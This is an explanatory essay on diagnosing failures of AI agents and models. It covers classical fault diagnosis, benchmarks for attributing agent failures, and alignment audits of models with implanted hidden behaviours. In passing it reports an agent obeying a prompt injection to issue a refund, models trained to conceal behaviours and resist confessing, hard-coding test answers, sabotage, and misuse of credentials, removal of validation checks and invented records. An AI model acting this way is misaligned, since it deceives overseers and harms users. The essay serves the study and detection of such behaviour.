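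Next, the diagnoser finds a time-out in the log. A time-out has a likelihood of 0.9 under F1 and 0.1 under each of the others. Multiplying these by the previous probabilities gives 0.45, 0.03 and 0.02, which add up to 0.50, so the probability of F1 rises to 0.9. If the log had shown no time-out, the likelihoods would have been 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and F2 would have become the most probable.

| Cause | Prior | After the alarm | Alarm and a logged time-out | Alarm and no logged time-out |
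|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| F2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| F3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

F2 remains 1.5 times as likely as F3 in every column because the time-out log can't distinguish them. Only a different kind of evidence, such as the feed check, can change that ratio. Whether 0.9 is high enough to justify a repair depends partly on how much harm the wrong repair would do.

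These probabilities can mislead if the list of causes is incomplete. Suppose the bank itself processes some orders twice when it is overloaded, and this cause isn't on the list. An overloaded bank is also slow, so the log contains time-outs and the calculation gives F1 a probability of 0.9. Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, warn that standard updating can misclassify an unlisted fault in this way. They add a test of whether each listed fault predicts the measurements well enough, and reject those that don't. This helps if the unlisted fault behaves differently from all the listed ones, but the test will occasionally reject the true cause.

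### Reiter's diagnosis from first principles

Priors and likelihoods require experience of past faults. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) showed how to work out the possible causes without that experience. His method needs a description of how the healthy components behave and connect, and an observation that contradicts that description.

The contradiction yields conflict sets, which are groups of components that cannot all be healthy, given the observation. Suppose the agent pays two invoices twice. The feed holds only one record of the first invoice, so the payment tool and the agent's list can't both be healthy. For the second invoice, the bank's own log shows that every reply arrived promptly, so the feed and the list can't both be healthy. The conflict sets are {tool, list} and {feed, list}.

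Any explanation must include at least one member of each conflict set. A set of components that does so is called a hitting set, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave some conflict unexplained. Here the minimal hitting sets are {list} and {tool, feed}. Either the list caused both double payments, or the tool caused one and the feed caused the other.

Reiter defines a diagnosis as a minimal set of components Δ such that the system description and the observation are consistent with every component outside Δ working correctly. He proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. His published search procedure could miss some diagnoses, an error that Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later corrected.

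Another of Reiter's examples, a small arithmetic circuit, shows how a conflict can involve a part whose output looks correct. Three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, each receive 3 and 2 and should produce 6. Adder A1 adds the results from M1 and M2, and adder A2 adds those from M2 and M3, so both adders should produce 12. A1 actually produces 10, while A2 produces 12.

One conflict set is {M1, M2, A1}, because if all three worked, A1 would produce 12. The other is {M1, M3, A1, A2}. If M3 and A2 work, A2's correct total implies that M2 produced 6. If M1 and A1 also work, A1 should again produce 12.

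There are four minimal hitting sets: {M1}, {A1}, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}. M2 can't be the only faulty part, because a wrong result from M2 would make both totals wrong, and A2's total is correct. M2 could still have produced 4 if a fault in M3 or A2 added the missing 2 back. Signature matching would never suggest either pair, because it rules out a fault in M2 when A2's total is correct. Cordier and colleagues prove that signature matching and Reiter's method agree when both make the same assumptions about faults that stay hidden or cancel out.

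A further measurement can rule out some diagnoses. If M1 turns out to have produced 6, {M1} is no longer a diagnosis and the other three remain. But a measurement can also replace the existing diagnoses with more complicated ones. If M2 produced 5, which none of the four diagnoses predicts, four new ones replace them, each with three faulty components.

Reiter's theory is still in use. *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (2026) combines it with software that checks a system while it runs. The framework also specifies only healthy behaviour, so the method remains valid however a component breaks, but it can't reject a diagnosis for requiring parts to break in an absurd way.

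### Faults that take time to show

Evidence about software often arrives as a sequence of events, and a fault may not affect any of them at first. In 1995, Meera Sampath and colleagues defined diagnosability for systems of this kind, which engineers call discrete-event systems. In their definition, the log records only some events, and the fault is not one of them. The fault is diagnosable if there is a fixed number n such that an observer can always tell from the log, with certainty and within n further events, that the fault has occurred.

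A fault is diagnosable if there is a number n such that, once at least n events have followed the fault, every run that could have produced the same log also contains the fault. If a run without the fault could have produced that log, the diagnoser can't be sure the fault occurred.

F3 fails this test in a simple version of the invoice system. The agent needs its list only when a supplier sends a reminder about an invoice the agent has already paid. Until then, an agent that has lost its list handles new invoices just as a healthy one would, so the logs are identical. Any number of new invoices may arrive before the next reminder, so no fixed n is large enough. The fault will probably show up eventually, but the company can't predict how many payments the agent will have made by then.

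The company could fix this by making every tenth event a question to the agent about an invoice it has already paid, and logging the answer. If the agent has lost its list, the log will show this within ten events. More generally, engineers tend to design the controller and the diagnoser separately, which can make faults harder to diagnose. In *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (1998), Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis propose designing them together.

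### Why intervening can succeed where watching fails

A longer log doesn't help if two causes would produce exactly the same log. Kong and colleagues give an example of a system with two controls, where the second control works at half strength in the faulty version. If the operator only ever uses the first control, the healthy and faulty versions behave identically, so even an endless log can't distinguish them. Moving the second control once makes the two versions respond differently, and a few more readings are enough to tell that difference from noise.

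*Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) distinguishes passive diagnosis, which uses routine measurements, from active diagnosis, which uses a deliberate test signal. Lightly tapping a car's brakes to check whether they work is active diagnosis.

In the invoice case, suppose 4% of payments involve a time-out, and half of those end in a double payment. The company never sees a double payment without a time-out. Two explanations fit the log. The obvious one is F1, in which the agent retries after a time-out. The other is F3, in which the agent loses entries from its list. Heavy load could cause that loss and also slow down the bank, so the time-out would be a side effect of the load and not the cause of the double payment.

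To tell the two causes apart, the company can switch off retries for a random half of its payments. Double payments will stop in that half if retries are the cause, but continue at 2% if the agent is losing its list. If 300 payments in that half include no double payments, the lost list is a poor explanation, because it would produce that result only about 0.2% of the time (0.98^300).

The random choice matters because if the company switched off all retries on a day when the load also happened to fall, double payments would stop under either explanation. One drawback of the experiment is that a person will have to resend some payments that really did fail.

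### Rerunning an agent to find the cause

Engineers often can't experiment on live payments, but they can rerun an agent in a copy of its environment with one thing changed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that claims about why an agent failed should rest on such experiments, or on a method validated against them. A person or a model reading a finished transcript can see that an error came before a failure, but not whether the agent would have failed without it.

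An agent may make a mistake at step 40 and fail at step 100. The mistake may have caused the failure, or the agent may cope badly with long histories. To test the first explanation, an engineer can restore the agent to a point after the mistake, replace the mistaken text with correct text of the same length, and let the agent continue. This tests only the effect of what the agent reads. If the mistake also sent money to the wrong supplier, editing the transcript doesn't reverse the payment, so the engineer has to restart from before the mistake to measure its full effect.

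The agent has to run again after its transcript is edited. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) explains that the edited transcript alone can't show whether the agent would have passed the error on or recovered from it.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) turns this into a procedure. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, the procedure has the model choose a step again many times, lets the agent continue after each choice, and measures how often the outcome is still bad. In the paper's example, a support agent issues a refund because a customer's message contained a hidden instruction. The step that issues the refund only carries out a decision made in the previous step.

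Rerunning an early step also gives the agent new chances at every later step, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah therefore picks the latest step where rerunning still makes a clear difference to the outcome.

This rule doesn't work when a failure requires mistakes at two steps. Suppose the agent pays twice only if it misreads a time-out and also skips a check of the ledger, and it makes each mistake 30% of the time when it repeats that step. Repeating one step while keeping the mistake at the other lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, so each step seems to account for 70 percentage points. Repeating both lowers the rate to 9%, a drop of 91 points, which is less than the 140 points the two steps seem to account for separately.

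Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could enter. The misread time-out contributes 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 if the ledger check is also repeated, and 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 if the skipped check stays in place. The average is 0.455 for each step, and the two shares add up to the correct total of 0.91. In a simulation with this structure, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45. He tested accuracy only on artificial examples with known causes, and the method doesn't cover tools with real side effects.

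A rerun also has to start from the same state as the original, which can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved an agent environment at 24 points and restored each one five times. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had omitted the position of the random number generator, so every copy had the same error. Saving that position removed all the differences. They used a fixed program in place of a language model, so their result measures only the environment's contribution. Shah notes that models on shared servers add more variation, even with deliberate randomness turned off.

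*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes ReplayRCA, a method that restores an agent and compares a run with a changed action against a placebo run that repeats the original one. If the failure disappears in both, the change didn't fix it. Another option is to test a suspected cause on new tasks. *ProbeAgent* (2026) generates tasks that keep the suspected condition but change the surroundings, then checks whether the agent makes the same mistake.

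### How far language models fit the theory

Every method here except the reruns needs a list of possible faults or faulty components. Reiter's theory requires a complete list in advance, and he acknowledges that the theory can't handle bridge faults, in which a circuit acquires a connection that isn't in the design.

Researchers have started listing the ways AI agents go wrong. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites MAST, a list of 14 failure modes drawn from more than 1,600 runs of multi-agent systems. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists ten, including using the wrong context, stopping too early and repeating a step in a loop. These lists help people describe what went wrong, but many of the entries are failures or errors rather than the faults that cause them. A monitor might observe that an agent stopped too early, for example, but the cause could be an unclear instruction,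 a truncated document or a flaw in the model's training.

An engineer can list the parts around a language model, such as its tools, instructions, stored notes and data feeds, and apply the theory to them quite well. All three faults in the invoice example could be in those parts. The model itself has no comparable parts list, because its developers trained it as a whole and did not assign separate jobs to its components. If every outside part is healthy, an engineer using these methods can conclude that the fault is in the model, but can't tell where in the model it is.

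The methods also need a standard of normal behaviour, and a language model has no complete specification to provide one. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes a substitute called AgentRx, in which a language model writes rules that a correct run should satisfy, and the system checks each step against them. The violations work like residuals. This is reasonable for routine tasks, but the rules can be wrong. A plausible rule such as "Never pay the same supplier twice in a week" would flag many legitimate payments.

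*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) applies Reiter's hitting sets to ordinary sentences. A language model flags groups of claims that contradict one another, and the program removes at least one claim from each group. Reiter's guarantee assumes a logical prover that never makes a mistake, but a language model can make mistakes. If the model misses a contradiction, a false claim may survive. If it wrongly flags a single true claim as self-contradictory, that claim forms a conflict set by itself, so every diagnosis must include it.

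## How accurately can software find the cause of a failure?

On a widely used test, the best methods of 2026 find the step that people blamed for an AI agent's failure about half the time. On long runs, they find it less than one time in five. These figures measure agreement with people's labels, and experiments that rerun failed agents have since cast doubt on what such labels mean.

### The Who&When benchmark

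Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced the test, called Who&When, in May 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026). In 126 of the runs, which average 9 steps, a program assembled the team. The other 58 runs average 29 steps and come from a system designed by people. Each run is labeled with the agent responsible and the step where it made the "decisive error".

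The decisive error is the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. To test a step, one would keep everything before it, replace the agent's action with a correct one and let the agents continue.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, another left a film out of the comparison at step 16, and the team answered five instead of six at step 19. The failure becomes visible at step 19, but the decisive error is at step 16, because the ranking retrieved earlier included the missing film.

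Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model to find the decisive error. In the simplest, the model reads the whole log at once. In the step-by-step method, it reads the log in order and judges at each step whether the error has just happened. In binary search, it picks the half of the log that contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model names the labelled step. Agent accuracy requires only the right agent, so it is usually much higher.

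With GPT-4o as the diagnoser, these methods performed poorly. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports step accuracies on half of the short runs of 15% for the whole log, 21% for step by step and 22% for binary search. On half of the long runs, they were 7%, 14% and 5%. Picking a step at random gets about 16% on the short runs and 6% on the long ones.

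Deng and colleagues reran the three methods, and ran several newer ones, on all 184 runs using models from 2026. The table shows their results with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The scores are comparable because every method used the same model and runs.

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
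| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| AgentRx | 59.8% | 38.6% | 67.9% |
| ErrorProbe | 59.8% | 43.5% | 65.2% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

Most of the progress is in choosing the exact step. Reading the whole log at once gets within three steps of the labeled step almost as often as DeFA does, and with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it did so slightly more often. But getting that close is easy in a nine-step run, where three steps either side of the label can cover seven of the nine.

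Better methods have improved accuracy even without better models. ErrorProbe looks for anomalies, traces backwards from the visible symptoms and uses specialised agents to check each hypothesis. In Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, it reached 39% on the short runs and 22% on the long ones, well above the three original methods.

### Checking rules and tracing dependencies

AgentRx checks a run against rules written by a model, then passes any violations to a model that names the decisive error. In Deng and colleagues' tests, it named the right step in 13 more runs than binary search when both used GLM-5.2, but in only 2 more with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 4 more with Qwen3.8-Max. They were testing AgentRx as a rival to their own method, so it might do better if its designers tuned it.

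DeFA maps how the steps in a run depend on one another. Some links follow from the agents' conventions, such as the link between a tool request and its result. A language model adds others, such as the link between a calculation and an earlier figure it uses. DeFA then flags steps that may break the task's requirements, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and picks the decisive error. This takes about nine model calls per run.

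DeFA's final shortlist contains the labelled step in 83% of runs, but DeFA picks that step in only 53%, so finding suspicious steps is considerably easier than deciding which one caused the failure. The links showing how errors spread help with that decision. When Deng and colleagues removed them but kept the same shortlist, accuracy fell from 53% to 40%.

Long runs are still difficult to diagnose. DeFA found 46% of decisive errors in runs of 11 to 32 steps but only 17% in runs of 33 to 130 steps, where the methods it was compared with found even fewer.

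Imperfect diagnoses can still be useful. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's output to a system that turns past failures into written instructions for later tasks. On 100 spreadsheet tasks, accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's own failure analysis.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model produces internal activity for each step of a log it reads. Several methods use this activity instead of asking the model for a written answer.

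In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B read about 2,500 runs, 1,496 of which had failed. They trained a small network to identify the decisive error from Qwen's activity at each step, including how far that activity departed from the average in successful runs. On Who&When, ReCast identified the right step in 45% of the short runs and 33% of the long ones, or 42% overall. The best prompting method they tested reached 40% on the short runs and 24% on the long ones.

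DeFA's accuracy of 49% to 53% is higher than ReCast's, on almost the same runs (ReCast's test left out two). But DeFA needs a language model to do several long analyses, while ReCast only needs the model to read the log.

ReCast is much more accurate when it has trained on failures from the same source as the test. With such training, it scores 84% on the AFTraj-2K benchmark and 91% on Who&When Pro, but it scores 27% to 36% on two sets of runs from a third benchmark, TraceElephant, for which it had no such training. A company whose agents fail in familiar ways might get good results from a trained diagnoser, but it shouldn't expect the same accuracy on new kinds of failure.

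The high score on *Who&When Pro* also reflects the benchmark's design. It contains 12,326 failures, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting one error. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes on its own. The runs also tend to be shorter than those in the original benchmark. Given the whole log at once, GLM-5.2 identified the right step in 70% of a sample of 300 Pro runs, compared with 18% on the original benchmark.

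Scores from different papers can conflict even on the same benchmark. On Pro text runs, Jin and colleagues measured at most 33% for the whole-log method, less than half the score Deng and colleagues reported. The two teams used different models and different selections of runs, so a small lead over a score from another paper is very weak evidence that a method is better.

Labeling where each failed run went wrong takes a lot of work, so Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues developed SOAP, which learns from failed runs without those labels. It first scores how unusual the model's activity is at each step. These scores tend to flag a step after the original mistake, because an early mistake often causes more conspicuous trouble later. For example, one agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and then spent many steps trying to recover.

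SOAP corrects for this by measuring how strongly each later step draws on each earlier one, and passing some of the later step's score back to the earlier one. Using a 9-billion-parameter model and tested on half of each set of runs, it reached 48% on the short runs and 34% on the long ones. The researchers used labels on another fifth of the runs to choose its settings, so it isn't entirely free of labels.

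### A model's activity can contain more than its answer

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, investigated why models answer these questions so badly. They tested seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they trained an activation probe to score every step and took the highest-scoring step as the diagnosis.

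The probes identified the right step in 37% to 48% of the short runs. The best of three prompting methods did so in 11% to 24%, depending on the model. On the long runs, the probes scored 18% to 29% and the best prompting method 4% to 18%. Information about the error was therefore present in the models' activity, but was often missing from their written answers.

The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from labelled examples and the prompted models did not. A probe may learn where this benchmark's labels usually fall, as well as what an error looks like. Judging from the percentages, the test set had only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so one long run changes the score on long runs by 3.6 percentage points.

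A second experiment is better evidence because it changed the models' answers. Language models contain attention heads, components that determine which earlier text the model draws on. Zheng and colleagues found some heads that tended to focus on the failing step, and others that contributed most to the step number in the model's answer. In a method they call grafting, they took a vote among the first group and fed the winning step into the second. Grafting beat every prompting method on step accuracy, for all seven models and both kinds of run. It needs labelled runs to choose the heads, but not to diagnose a new failure.

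Much larger models do better with an ordinary prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52% of the short runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39% of the long ones. The researchers probed only the small open models, so the study doesn't show whether the larger models' internal activity also contains better answers than the ones they write down.

### Is the decisive error really decisive?

A decisive error is defined as a step whose correction would make the run succeed. Researchers can test this by correcting the step and continuing the run, but they seldom do. More often, a person or model reads the log and judges what would have happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found only one paper that restored an agent partway through a run and let the same agent continue, and the other found three. Some projects do execute corrections,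 including *AgenTracer* (2025), which used them to produce training labels.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested such labels on coding agents. They restarted the agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs, 15,576 times in total, and measured how often it succeeded in the steps it had left.

The method tracks the agent's chance of success after each step of a run. Suppose an agent solves a task in 60% of its attempts. In one failed run, its chance is still 60% after step 5, drops to 20% after step 6 and reaches zero at step 20. Step 6 then accounts for 40 of the 60 percentage points lost, or two-thirds of the failure. If V(t) is the chance of success after step t, the loss at that step is V(t − 1) − V(t), and the losses over a failed run add up to the chance the agent had at the start.

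Four OpenAI models read the same runs and together named 162 steps as the first mistake in a run. Only 7 of these were the step where the agent's chance of success dropped most. Shen and colleagues also measured the chance of success just before and after 95 of these steps. They found no drop at 64 of them, a drop of less than 20 percentage points at 27, and a larger drop at only 4. The results were similar for a second, weaker agent.

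The biggest drop in the chance of success usually came early. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. The agent had typically adopted a wrong idea while reading files, but the models tended to blame a later step, where the agent stated the idea in full or acted on it. A human annotator had similar trouble. The researchers tested 10 of the steps that the annotator blamed, and the chance of success did not drop at 5 of them.

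These results are less damning than they look, because the measurements are noisy and many failures had no single turning point. With 16 restarts on each side of a step, a real drop in the chance of success from 35% to 25% would go undetected about a third of the time. In 30 of the 47 failures, the agent's chance of success fell gradually, and simulations suggest that even the full procedure finds the exact step with the biggest drop only 28% of the time.

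Measuring how much each step lowers the chance of success can also miss a decisive error that the agent nearly always makes. Suppose an agent misreads a refund policy 95% of the time it gets to that page. Its chance of success is already about 5% before the misreading, so the misreading lowers it by only about 5 percentage points. Yet correcting that step could make the run succeed. The drop shows where a run became worse than the agent's own average, which already reflects the frequent misreading.

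### Testing a diagnosis by carrying it out

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested corrections directly in a simulated online retailer where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. A diagnoser read a failed run, chose a step and proposed one replacement action. The researchers restored the state before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent continue from there five times.

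The researchers compared this with placebo runs that repeated the original action, because agents often recover by luck. When they restarted runs from a random step without correcting anything, 28% succeeded.

On 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the largest gain of the 13 models, raising the success rate by 51 percentage points over the placebo. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the smallest gain, at 32 points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to support a ranking. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

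In one of these failures, corrections at two different steps helped, so a benchmark with one labelled step would have unfairly marked one of them wrong. The agent had paid a customer's compensation and then sent an incomplete email at step 43. Most diagnosers rewrote the email, and nearly all of those corrections succeeded five times out of five, compared with one in five for the placebo. Two models instead told the agent to look up an order at step 34, which succeeded three times out of five, compared with none for the placebo. Another model changed a refund at step 42, which never succeeded, although repeating the agent's own action there succeeded three times out of five.

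### What this does to reported accuracy

The Who&When benchmark can understate accuracy, because it counts valid alternative causes as wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several plausible causes, and that earlier conclusions that models are weak at attribution came largely from benchmarks that allow only one.

Disagreement between annotators also limits the score a perfect diagnoser could get. In Shen and colleagues' study, the human annotator and a model following the same instructions gave the same answer on 15 of 30 failed runs. If Who&When's labels are equally uncertain, a diagnoser as good as a second annotator would score about 50%, which is close to DeFA's result. This estimate is rough because the study used different runs from Who&When and one of its annotators was a model.

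People agree more when the question is simpler. *CatchBench* (2026) describes another dataset, in which annotators labelled 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect and agreed 89% of the time. Part of that agreement probably comes from steps that are obviously fine. But judging whether a step was wrong takes much less guesswork than judging whether the run would have succeeded without it.

Reported accuracy can also be too high. Canale and Soulis cite a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always blaming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on several existing benchmarks. The accuracy of this method fell to near chance on failures where a replay could confirm which step was decisive. In ReplayRCA, forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the last step reduced its score from 45 points to 28.

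Agreement with other models is an unreliable substitute for running a test. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of the ReplayRCA failures, the highest rate of any model, but ranked only eighth at repairing them. Similarly, Shen and colleagues found that GPT-6 Luna, a small model, agreed most closely with the other judges but ranked fourth at finding the steps where the agent's chance of success fell.

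Statistics about the causes of many failures can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 9,199 runs in which a hidden attack had made an agent act unsafely. In 85% of them, the attack had arrived in a response from an outside service. The benchmark's designers had put the attack there in 85% of the tasks, so the figure isn't evidence that such responses are especially dangerous.

### The gap between detecting and diagnosing

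Attribution benchmarks usually give the diagnoser a run already labeled as failed, so they don't measure detection. ReplayRCA comes closer to measuring both detection and attribution. In a second experiment, Canale and Soulis had five models supervise runs without indicating which would fail. Before each action that the agent could not undo, such as a refund, the supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it, with only one replacement allowed per run. The test mixed the 62 failing runs with 25 that were going to succeed.

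| Supervisor | Stepped in on failing runs | Stepped in on successful runs | Gain on failing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 46 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 44 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 36 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 33 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 31 points |

The supervisors stepped in on at least 95% of the failing runs, but their corrections raised the success rate by only 31 to 46 percentage points, a gap of about 50 to 70 points. This gap probably overstates how hard diagnosis is, because a supervisor can understand the problem and still be unable to solve it with one action. But each run gave the supervisor an average of 17 chances to step in, so some interventions may have been lucky guesses.

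Most of the successful runs came from a stronger agent, so a supervisor might have recognised the agent's style instead of the failure. Canale and Soulis checked this with extra successful runs from the weaker agents. The supervisors raised false alarms on 8% of these, compared with 18% of the stronger agent's successful runs. Supervisors relying on style would have raised more false alarms on the weaker agents' runs.

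Of the four supervisors tested both with hindsight and live, only GPT-6.1 Sol did clearly better with hindsight. It gained 45 points when it read a finished run and knew the run had failed, but 31 when it supervised the same runs live. During live supervision, it tended to step in early and tell the agent to read something, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake later. For the other three supervisors, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

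The gap narrows in some cases. Allowing more reasoning raised Claude Haiku 5.5's score on finished runs from 32 points to 47, although the model used about twelve times as much reasoning text. When diagnosers chose to correct the final step themselves, they succeeded 90% of the time, because those failures were usually caused by one missing action at the end.

Detection itself is less reliable when the monitor has to find a mistake in a transcript without knowing whether the run succeeded. In Shen and colleagues' study, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in 46 of the 47 failed runs, but also in 8 of 10 successful ones. Two older models, GPT-5.5 and o3, raised fewer false alarms but reported no mistake in about a quarter of the failures. Some successful runs may well have contained mistakes that the agent later corrected, but a monitor that reports all of them is a poor guide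 to whether a run needs help.

Shen and colleagues calculated how these errors would affect a repairer that restarted each run at the step a model had blamed. Expected success would fall by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the repairer would also restart runs that were going to succeed. Restarting when the measured chance of success had fallen well below that of a fresh attempt would raise expected success from 44% to 57%, assuming the repairer left successful runs alone.

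The researchers then actually restarted 30 of the failed runs, eight times each. The new attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had continued. Restarting this way requires knowing when a run is no longer worth continuing, but not why it failed. Measuring when that happens took an average of 331 extra runs per failure, including about 55 used only to test the models' labels.

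## Can the cause be found and corrected inside the model?

A log can show that the invoice agent sent a second payment at step 6, and a rerun can show that changing step 6 prevents the failure, but neither explains why the model tends to send second payments. The cause could be training examples of agents resending anything unconfirmed, a reinforcement learning grader that counted completed payments and ignored duplicates, or an instruction such as "never leave a supplier unpaid". Or training may have strengthened an internal representation, such as that of a careless character, that affects payments and many other behaviors.

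All four could produce the same log, but they need different repairs. They can also be steps in one causal chain, because data and rewards affect behaviour only by changing what is inside the model.

### Reading conversations at scale

Developers first have to find out what a model is disposed to do, including things nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses models as judges to do this. The judges search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood got worse. They then look for anything ChatGPT did that might explain the change, quote the evidence and write a diagnosis. Models then group the diagnoses to find recurring problems.

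In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data without specifying whether to delete a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking or making a backup, and the user complained that all their data was gone. The judge needed that complaint to identify the mistake, because another user might have wanted whole rows deleted.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. That helps the judges decide where to look, but it is weak evidence that any single conversation contains a violation. If 1% of other conversations contained one, only about 2% of the conversations with worsening mood would.

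As a check, the judges compared three models using only the text of conversations, and found differences that OpenAI already knew about. For example, GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements. On a separate test set labelled by experts, GPT-5 was a better judge than o3, which was better than o1, so the method should improve as models improve.

It misses faults that users enjoy, such as flattery, and false answers that they believe. The diagnoses also describe only behaviour. "It should have asked which cells to delete" describes well what ChatGPT did wrong, and many similar cases would suggest a disposition rather than an accident. But OpenAI couldn't tell from them whether to change the data, the reward or the instructions.

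### Auditing models with a known flaw

Nobody knows the true cause of most faults in real conversations, which makes it hard to score a diagnosis. Researchers therefore train a flaw into a model and test whether an auditor can find it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that in 2025 one of its agents held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. Anthropic also used auditing agents to assess Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

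*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or hard-coding answers to pass software tests. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents that described the model behaving that way. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

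The investigator was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could chat with the target model and use one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, which succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool. In three of the setups below, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool.

| Extra tool | What it does | Successful audits |
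|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with helper | The target continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with helper | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | The target continues an answer that the tool has begun | 51.6% |
| Petri | Supplies conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Changes the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

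Without a helper, the first three tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator rarely used them well. The investigator never tried text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. Honesty steering made the audits worse because the steered models often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, which the investigator then pursued.

User sampling, which makes a model write users' messages, sometimes came close to revealing the cause of a behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. Under user sampling, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training conversations. The investigator then tested how the model treated people from different companies. With user sampling, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of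 16 audits, depending on how the researchers had implanted it, but rarely found it with chat alone.

In other audits, the investigator had the evidence and still got the diagnosis wrong. One model hard-coded test answers, and a tool that reads internal activity showed that it was representing the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked for hard-coding. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

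Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. The average success rate across tools was 51% for the easiest group of models and 22% for the hardest, which were trained on example conversations and with a method that penalised confessions. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A stronger investigator would probably do better, but the test allowed a generous ten guesses, and flaws added in a brief round of training may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually.

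Auditors do better when the model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models. This is reassuring about open sabotage, although five models is a small sample.

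OpenAI also uses auditing agents, which change a task or its environment, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that were in the way, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Nobody knows how many faults the agents missed, whereas researchers can count the misses when they have implanted the faults themselves.

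### Directions and features

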